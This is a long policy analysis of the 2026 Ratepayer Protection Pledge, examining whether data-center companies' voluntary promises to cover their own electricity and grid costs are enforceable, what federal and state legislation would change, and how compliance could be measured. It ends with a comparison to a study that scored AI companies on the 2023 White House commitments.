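If the lower forecasts are right, PJM was about to commit customers to 15 years of payments for plants they did not need, and the delay has saved them money. If the forecasts are too low, data centers will open in 2028 without enough power plants to serve them, and PJM will have bought too little to close the gap. PJM plans to set a final target on 28 April 2027, using new figures from the companies that own the local power lines.

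## Enforcement: what happens if a company does not comply

The pledge sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, makes no agency responsible for enforcement and gives customers no right to sue. By contrast, under PJM's emergency plan, the owner of a new power plant that misses its commitments could owe penalties for up to three years. CEPR's *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a Pinky Swear* lists audits of energy use, fines and public reporting among the tools the White House could have included.

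If a signatory paid for half of a $100 million substation and left the rest to other customers, a household that wanted to enforce the pledge would need to rely on some other law. A claim for breach of contract would probably fail because a contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the pledge contains no clear promise from the government. Even if a court found that the pledge was a contract, American courts generally don't let members of the public sue over a promise made to the government unless the contract shows that the parties meant to allow it.

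A promise can sometimes be binding without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed by doing so, a rule called promissory estoppel. A town might argue that it approved a data center only because the owner had promised to protect households. In the closest precedent, a Michigan appeals court in 1993 rejected Ypsilanti Township's attempt to stop General Motors from closing a plant for which the township had granted tax breaks. The court treated the company's hopeful statements about jobs as ordinary salesmanship. The pledge has firmer wording, so a town might do better, but this argument is untested.

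### What the proclamation can do

The two numbered paragraphs that follow the words "do hereby proclaim" in Trump's proclamation don't direct an agency to act or set a consequence for a company that doesn't comply. One makes the commitments national policy, and the other records that seven companies "have accepted the terms" of the pledge. The proclamation's opening paragraphs state that the companies "must pay for the full cost" of their energy and infrastructure, which reads like an order, but those paragraphs are background.

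A proclamation has legal force only if the president has authority for it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress has given presidents such authority in some areas. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962, for example, lets a president proclaim tariffs on imports that threaten national security, and an importer who refuses to pay them breaks the law.

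Trump's proclamation cites the Constitution and U.S. law in general but no specific statute. The Federal Power Act, the obvious one to cite, would not have helped much because it leaves retail rates to the states.

The president can still use the proclamation to tell federal agencies what he wants, and they can pursue it with the powers they already have. The Department of Energy did this in October when it cited the pledge in its filing to FERC, although it could only urge FERC to act. A later president could abandon the policy at any time, while a 15-year electricity contract would stay in force.

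### Consumer protection and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against companies that broke voluntary promises about privacy. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. This use of the FTC's power has not been tested on the pledge.

The FTC's authority over deceptive statements would be harder to use here. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their decisions about a product. A family in Virginia buys its electricity from Dominion, not Google, and is unlikely to choose a search engine based on who paid for a substation.

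A broken promise also may not have been deceptive when it was made, for example if a company sincerely planned a power plant in March 2026 and canceled it in 2028. The FTC would have a better case against a specific false claim, such as an advertisement stating that a company had already paid for all its grid upgrades. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and an administration that promotes the pledge may not want to accuse the signatories of deception.

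Many state consumer laws let individuals sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements weren't conventional advertisements. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. California voters later limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. A household with a higher electricity bill has lost money, but it would probably have to show that the company's statement, and not just its data center, caused the loss. Nobody appears to have tested this argument on the pledge.

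Investors can sue separately under federal securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to its share price. Courts often dismiss such suits when the statement is a general one about good conduct. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard over its code of ethics, which its chief executive had violated, because the court considered such codes aspirational. The law also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings. A precise claim, such as that 500 megawatts of new supply was already running, would be easier to challenge.

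This route is also untested for the pledge. Even if it worked, it would do little for households, because the compensation would go to shareholders. A company that avoids paying for a transmission line saves money, so its shareholders may have no grounds for complaint until the public finds out.

### Promises in rate cases and contracts

The most reliable way to make the promise enforceable is to write it into a tariff, a settlement or a utility contract. Commissions and courts routinely enforce these, although most of the new large-load contracts are too recent to have been tested by a major default.

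Where the promise appears affects how easily the utility can enforce it. If a company tells a state commission that it will pay for the whole $100 million substation, and the commission makes this a condition of service, the utility can bill the company and draw on its collateral. The utility has a much weaker claim if the promise appears only in a witness's testimony or a press release.

A published tariff can make an outside promise harder to enforce. Under the filed-rate doctrine, a regulated company may charge only the rates that its regulator has on file. In *AT&T v. Central Office Telephone* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a customer could not enforce promises of better service that AT&T had made outside its published tariff. The case concerned telephones, and states have their own versions of the doctrine for electricity. But by the same logic, if an approved tariff charges a data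 center $60 million for the substation and other customers $40 million, a household probably can't use the pledge in court to make the data center pay the $40 million. It would have to ask the commission to change the tariff.

### Whether an unenforceable promise matters

Critics argue that the pledge changes nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can enforce the pledge.
2. The companies that signed it do not set electricity rates.
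3. A promise that nobody can enforce, about rates its makers do not set, has no effect on what customers pay.

Ari Peskoe of Harvard, quoted in a blog post from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, concludes that the pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states control electricity markets and rates. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, focuses on enforcement. In Cato's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says* (2026), he endorses the goal but calls the approach "thoughts and prayers" and prefers reforms that would bring more competition to electricity markets.

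The critics are right about enforcement, at least until a commission or utility turns the promise into a binding term. They are also right that the companies don't set rates, but this matters less than Peskoe suggests, because companies take sides in rate cases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft opposed AEP Ohio's version of its data center tariff in 2024. If the pledge led them to support such tariffs, it would help consumers even though the commission would still decide.

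It is harder to show that the pledge has had this effect, because most approved large-load tariffs predate it, and in Wisconsin the stricter terms came from the commission, not Microsoft.

The pledge's supporters have said little about what happens if a company breaks it. *AFPI Responds to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Ellis, 2026), a statement from the Trump-allied think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that data centers can spare ratepayers the cost "by following the pledge". That is true, but the critics doubt that companies will follow it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026), endorses the principle that data centers should pay their own way and says the pledge "would require" operators to cover their costs, which a voluntary pledge can't do.

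On its web page, the White House acknowledges that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, questioned whether anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators, electricity buyers and electricity sellers determine the price of power. The White House replies that the pledge "now has commitments from every one of them".

Governors signed the pledge in July, but the state commissions that approve rates did not, and some governors don't appoint their state's commissioners. The added signatures also don't make the promises enforceable. If a data center refuses to pay for a line, a utility that has signed the pledge has no more legal power over it than before. Signing may make the utility more likely to propose a strict tariff, which would be useful, but the commission's approval, not the pledge, would make the tariff binding.

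A better defense of the pledge is that a company known for breaking it could have trouble getting its next project approved. Technology companies need local permits, and in an August poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65 percent of respondents and 52 percent of Republicans said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

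This pressure is strongest before construction, when a county can still refuse a permit, and much weaker 12 years later, when the data center may be closing and the utility is looking for someone to pay off the substation. It also works better on a company that is still expanding than on one that has stopped.

The pledge also gives regulators a principle that the largest companies have publicly accepted. Ohio's commission cited it in an order on data centers that return to default service, and PJM cited it in proposing a definition of new capacity. Both had reasons to act anyway, so the citations are modest evidence that the pledge influenced them. It appears to have had some effect, but that effect depends on others using powers they already had.

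### State laws that bind

States can require by law what the pledge leaves voluntary, as Missouri did before the pledge existed. A press release in The Missouri Times, *New White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge Mirrors Missouri's Landmark SB 4* (2026), presents the pledge as proof that the state's law was ahead of its time.

In Oklahoma, House Bill 2992 would make large electricity users pay for the infrastructure and power they need. *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026) describes a version that applies to new facilities that add at least 75 megawatts of demand, but not to traditional industrial customers. The state Senate later passed a revised version unanimously, according to *Senate Backs Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill* (McCarville Report).

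New Jersey's General Assembly passed a bill under which data centers would pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request for ten years. In WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay*, Brian Lipman, the state's advocate for utility customers, argued that if New Jersey alone required data centers to bring their own generation, they would move across the river to Pennsylvania. Both states are in PJM, so New Jersey customers would face the same increase in wholesale prices without the jobs or tax revenue.

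The pledge has no standard terms, and companies negotiate separately in each state, so they still have a reason to avoid strict ones. A nationwide pledge could in theory remove that reason by holding each company to the same strict terms everywhere.

State laws also can't override federally approved charges. Maryland's RELIEF Act prohibits utilities from passing certain grid costs of data centers on to other customers, according to Energy Storage Wire's *Maryland RELIEF Act Bars Data Center Grid Costs from Utility Bills*. But the Supreme Court held in *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986) that a state must respect FERC's division of wholesale costs when it sets retail rates. Maryland can probably decide which of its own customers pay for a regional transmission line, but it can't cancel its share of the cost. That is why its complaint about lines serving Virginia's data centers went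 to FERC.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress has tried to turn part of the pledge into law. The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026. The bill would add a new standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA).

The standard appears in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the House Energy and Commerce Committee considered in July. Under the standard, a utility's rates for a large data center would have to recover "the full, incremental cost of any generation, transmission, or distribution upgrade" needed to serve the data center, even if it left early. The utility would also have to obtain financial guarantees or contributions before it built anything.

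This standard is stricter than the pledge because it has no qualifier like "adequate" and covers a data center whether or not its owner has signed anything. But it doesn't address the wholesale price effect, because a data center that buys power from existing plants may not need any upgrade that the utility could charge for.

The bill covers only data centers that have a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at a single site or campus and that request or sign an electricity contract after the bill becomes law. The standard would not apply to a company with two separate 90-megawatt campuses, although their combined peak demand is 180 megawatts. Either campus alone would be large enough for AEP Ohio's tariff.

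An earlier version of the bill covered any customer of 100 megawatts or more. After the committee limited it to data centers, groups representing other heavy users, including the American Iron and Steel Institute, dropped their objections. The data center industry then objected to the change, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026). Google and Microsoft had backed the bill, according to *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026), which also suggested that the narrower definition could lead to lawsuits.

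*Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that a steel mill using 100 megawatts would place the same demand on the grid as a data center using that much but be treated differently. This is right on the principle of cost causation, since a $50 million substation costs the same whoever uses it. The best reply is that, in practice, a rule limited to data centers would cover most of the risk, because they account for most of the sudden growth and many of the speculative requests. That would justify starting with data centers, but not exempting new steel mills permanently.

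### A duty to consider

The bill's main weakness is that states would not have to adopt the standard. Each state commission would only have to begin considering it within a year and decide within two. PURPA requires a commission to hold a public hearing, issue a written decision, and give its reasons if it declines to adopt a standard. A commission could therefore decide that its ordinary business rates were good enough and comply with federal law while households continued to pay part of a data center's costs.

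The bill would also exempt a state from this process if its commission had already considered a comparable standard or its legislature had voted on one. The text requires only that the legislature "has voted on" the standard, so a state whose legislature voted it down would apparently also be exempt.

A duty to consider still has some value because it puts the subject on a commission's agenda, and PURPA gives electricity customers a right to take part. The weak wording also has a constitutional reason. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld PURPA by five votes to four, partly because states only had to consider its standards. Later decisions established that Congress can't order states to run a federal program. Congress could impose a binding rule through FERC instead, but that would take over some decisions that states have traditionally made.

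Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" the spread of large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill was useful as a sign of bipartisan support but would have a more limited direct effect. Even in the House, many of the votes in favor were unenthusiastic. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, called the bill "imperfect" (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

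### The Senate's binding alternative

Senate Democrats blocked the House bill because it was voluntary. On 17 September Martin Heinrich of New Mexico objected to passing it without a vote and offered his own bill, which would have required large customers to finance the grid equipment they need. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, blocked Heinrich's bill (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026).

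On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the House bill, but the motion needed 60 votes to pass. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless", and John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Both may have been right. The bill was weak, but passing it would not have prevented Congress from passing a stronger one later.

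The Senate passed a stronger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The bill would mainly overhaul permitting for energy projects. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it would also direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. States could use the revenue to lower rates for existing customers. The bill needs the House's approval to become law.

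Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate is for data centers in general, so it would include companies that never signed the pledge.

The bill would do more than the pledge to settle who pays for transmission, because FERC could order companies to pay. It is less clear whether a duty to cover a data center's own electricity costs would include the higher wholesale prices that other customers pay. Utilities would also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, which neither the pledge nor the House bill requires.

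## How compliance could be checked

Public pressure works only if people can tell whether a company has kept its promises, and the pledge does little to help them. The White House text does not require the companies to report anything, and it has no unit for measuring new supply, no auditor and no public list of projects. When the companies signed, Power Magazine asked the industry whether the commitments might eventually include dollar amounts or megawatts, but the text still has neither. The proclamation (Trump, 2026) does not order any agency to review the companies' progress.

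### Progress reports since March

The White House's July press release, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), is the closest thing to an official progress report. It claims that the pledge is "already delivering real relief" and lists deals in seven states. Most of the listed benefits are forecasts, and the release doesn't compare any company's actions with its commitments under the pledge. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* points out that the deals with announced savings all predated the pledge.

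The savings are also hard to verify. In Michigan, DTE Energy forecast $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years from its contract with Google. DTE also promised not to seek another rate increase until at least 2028, but only if Google and Oracle both get their data centers running. In Louisiana, Entergy expects its deals with Meta to save customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years, or about $150 million a year. Meta's figure at the March signing came to about $43 million a year. The two estimates may cover different agreements, but nobody can reconcile them without seeing the contracts.

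Latitude Media reported that utilities had asked regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases by late July. Data centers are only one reason for those requests, so the total doesn't show that the pledge has failed.

Other official publications contain even less. The White House web page lists each signatory's name, type and website, but no projects, megawatts or payments. The EPA statement on the July expansion repeats the five commitments without any figures on compliance. In the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), a collection of statements from new signers, Indiana Michigan Power describes its signature as "reaffirming" a principle it already followed. Its tariff is strict enough to make that believable, but if the company was already doing what it promised, its signature is not evidence that the pledge changed anything.

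None of the seven original signatories appears to have published a report that goes through the commitments and gives figures for its own data centers. They have announced power plants, utility deals and training programs, but readers can't tell from these announcements which data centers lack them.

### What to measure

The first three commitments concern measurable amounts, so someone could check each one by comparing what a company's data centers required with what the company provided.

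| Commitment | What to compare | Who has the data | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New power supply | Dependable capacity added and peak demand added, for each grid area and year | Companies hold the contracts, grid operators rate the plants, and utilities meter the demand | New plants usually are; contracts and each site's demand usually are not |
| 2. Delivery upgrades | The cost of upgrades that the data centers trigger and the amount the company pays | Utilities, transmission owners and grid operators | Many project costs are; one customer's payments often are not |
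| 3. Unused power | The company's minimum payments and the utility's unrecovered investment | Utilities and state commissions | Tariffs are; special contracts are often confidential |

Power supply has to be compared separately for each area and year, because a plant built too far away or too late doesn't relieve a local shortage.

### An imaginary 500-megawatt data center

Suppose one of the signatories opens a data center in 2028 that grows to 500 megawatts by 2030. The company contracts with a new 400-megawatt solar farm nearby, which opens in 2029. It also pays the local utility, through a special rate, for a new 600-megawatt gas plant that opens in 2031. The grid operator counts 10 percent of the solar farm's maximum output and 80 percent of the gas plant's as dependable. (Both percentages are illustrative.)

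| Year | Peak demand | Dependable capacity added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 200 MW | 0 MW | −200 MW |
| 2029 | 350 MW | 40 MW | −310 MW |
| 2030 | 500 MW | 40 MW | −460 MW |
| 2031 | 500 MW | 520 MW | +20 MW |

The company pays the full $50 million cost of connecting the data center to the grid. The data center also requires a $150 million network upgrade. The company pays $90 million of that, and the utility recovers the other $60 million from its customers in general.

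The utility spreads the gas plant's $1.2 billion cost evenly over 40 years, which comes to $30 million a year before the utility's return. The company must pay that $30 million every year until its contract ends in 2043, even if the data center is idle. These payments total $360 million over the plant's first 12 years.

Whether the company has kept its promises depends on the definitions:

| Commitment | A definition under which it complied | A definition under which it did not |
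|---|---|---|
| 1. New power supply | Enough dependable capacity by 2031: 520 MW for 500 MW of demand | Enough in every year: 40 MW for 500 MW of demand in 2030 |
| 2. Delivery upgrades | Paying for the connection: $50 million of $50 million | Paying for the connection and the network upgrade: $140 million of $200 million |
| 3. Unused power | Making every payment the contract requires: $360 million of $360 million | Guaranteeing the whole cost of the plant: $360 million of $1.2 billion |

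For power supply, the yearly definition is better because households pay for a shortage in the year it happens. In 2028 the company could still truthfully announce 1,000 megawatts of new generation for a 500-megawatt data center. But if the utility had already decided to build the gas plant, only the solar farm would be additional, and the 460-megawatt shortfall would never close.

A test of delivery upgrades that ignores the network upgrade is hard to defend, because Commitment 2 explicitly mentions network upgrades. The company's best argument is that its regular transmission charges will eventually cover the missing $60 million, which would make its payment "adequate". If the test also included regional lines, and the data center were responsible for $80 million of a new line but paid none of it upfront, the share the company had paid would fall to half of a $280 million total.

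For unused power, the strict definition may be unfair to the company, because the plant will probably still have some value when the contract ends. A fairer test would count only the part of the remaining $840 million that becomes a stranded cost, but nobody will know that figure until about 2043. Until then, an auditor could only compare the guaranteed payments and any collateral with an estimate of the loss.

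### Missing data

An outsider would struggle to get the numbers needed to do these calculations for a real data center. In *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads*, Eberle and Kadoch (2026) of the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators, found that much of the necessary information is unavailable or covered by nondisclosure agreements. They expect regulators to know less than developers about how a proposed data center would affect the grid. Martin and Peskoe found that confidential contracts can also hide a shift in costs from a company to other ratepayers.

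Companies can reasonably argue for keeping prices confidential, because a published price could help a competitor or weaken a company's negotiating position with the next utility. This argument is much weaker for withholding a data center's peak demand or the share of an upgrade that its owner paid for.

Even electricity use is largely estimated. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 data centers used about 82 terawatt-hours a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) models national use from shipments of computer equipment, the power each device needs and simulations of cooling systems, and projects that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. Such modeling is a sensible way to estimate a national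 total, but it can't show how much power one Meta data center in Ohio drew on the hottest afternoon of the year.

Planned data centers are even harder to count, because a developer may ask several utilities to serve the same project. If the owner of the imaginary data center had approached three utilities, their combined forecasts might show 1,500 megawatts of new demand, and the company's 520 megawatts of dependable capacity would look like about a third of what it had promised. A company could also overstate its compliance by counting one power plant toward two data centers.

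A shared register with a single entry for each project and each plant, updated as the project grows, would fix both errors. The Department of Energy asked for this kind of tracking in its October filing, Howland reported. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission survey lists similar tools that states and grid operators already use, including mandatory registration of large customers and checks on whether their demand is growing as planned. A utility that profits from building has little reason to lower its own forecast, and Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that the way utilities make money is one thing complicating efforts to remove speculative projects.

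Complete data on all three commitments would still not show whether data centers had raised household bills, because nobody can observe what those bills would have been without them. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that it is hard even to separate the cost of serving data centers from the cost of serving other customers. Utilities in the PJM region were already investing in their grids before the AI boom.

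### Federal surveys

Three weeks after the signing, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the Energy Information Administration that Congress and the public "lack the data necessary to hold these companies accountable", according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. The senators argued in the letter, which Warren's office published, that a 1974 law already lets the agency require major energy users to report their consumption.

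On 25 March, the date of that letter, EIA launched pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center, so a company with ten sites could choose to report on only one. In its reply to Warren, EIA said that the type of federal approval it was using for the pilots required responses to be voluntary. Senator Warren's office (2026) announced in April that EIA planned to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots.

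The agency proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the annual survey would start in 2027 and cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, with about 1,400 respondents. The notice doesn't state whether responding would be mandatory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs federal approval.

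The bigger limitation for checking the pledge is that the agency would publish only aggregate results. Researchers could replace some of their estimates with measured national figures, but they couldn't use those figures to check whether Google or xAI had brought enough power to a particular grid. The survey is also about energy use, so it is unlikely to show who paid for a substation.

Utilities may provide a second source of federal data. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that Congress gave final approval to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December. The act requires the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the electricity industry, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). The resulting sales figures may not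 identify individual data centers.

PJM's new registry could be more useful because it tracks individual customers. Utilities will have to report customers using 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒. The registry would supply the demand figures for Commitment 1, and the database that FERC suggested in June would supply the upgrade costs for Commitment 2. Outsiders could do much of the checking in PJM, but only if both sources identified individual data centers and were public.

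### State reporting rules

State commissions can already demand information from the utilities they regulate. Eberle and Kadoch caution that a commission may need a new law to get it from a data center company, which isn't a utility. They recommend regular reporting for long-term information and investigations for specific questions.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires very large customers to tell their utility whether they have made a similar request for power elsewhere in the state. This should reduce double counting within Texas, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had also applied in Oklahoma, and the disclosure goes to the utility, not the public. The extra reports that Wisconsin's commission ordered on We Energies' tariff could become some of the better sources on Commitment 3 if they compare what data centers pay with what the utility has spent on them.

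### The 2023 AI commitments

The White House has obtained voluntary promises from some of these companies before. In 2023, under President Joe Biden, 15 AI companies made eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Those commitments had no monitoring system either. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one by scoring all 16 companies.

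The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They gave a point only if they found evidence in material the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 76 percent of the time. The full team settled the remaining scores.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Among the other companies that later signed the energy pledge, Google scored 77 percent, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Oracle and xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, averaging 17 percent.

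A low score did not prove that a company had broken its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company might have had good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores were also weak evidence of compliance. Fourteen companies received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such products. The study also couldn't show whether the commitments had changed companies' behavior.

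The same method would work for parts of the energy pledge. A researcher could check whether a company has a separate rate in every state where it has built since March 2026, or whether it has started a training program near each site. Companies that built nothing would again need to be treated separately, because otherwise they would get full marks.

The scoring method used for the 2023 commitments would work badly for power supply, where compliance depends on how much power is supplied and by when. The owner of the imaginary data center would get a point for announcing 1,000 megawatts in a press release, even while it was 460 megawatts short. But better evidence exists for electricity than for most AI safety practices, because meters record demand, grid operators rate power plants and commissions examine utilities' accounts. A scorecard for the pledge could therefore be more reliable than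 the 2023 one if the organizations that hold this evidence released it.

Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, tailored to each type of company, and public reports on what the companies had done, for example after six months. For the energy pledge, the six-month mark was 4 September 2026. A useful report could have one page per data center, listing its peak demand, the dependable capacity its owner has added, the cost of upgrades and who paid for them, and the minimum payments left in its contract. State commissions could check the figures against confidential contracts and publish the results without revealing any prices.
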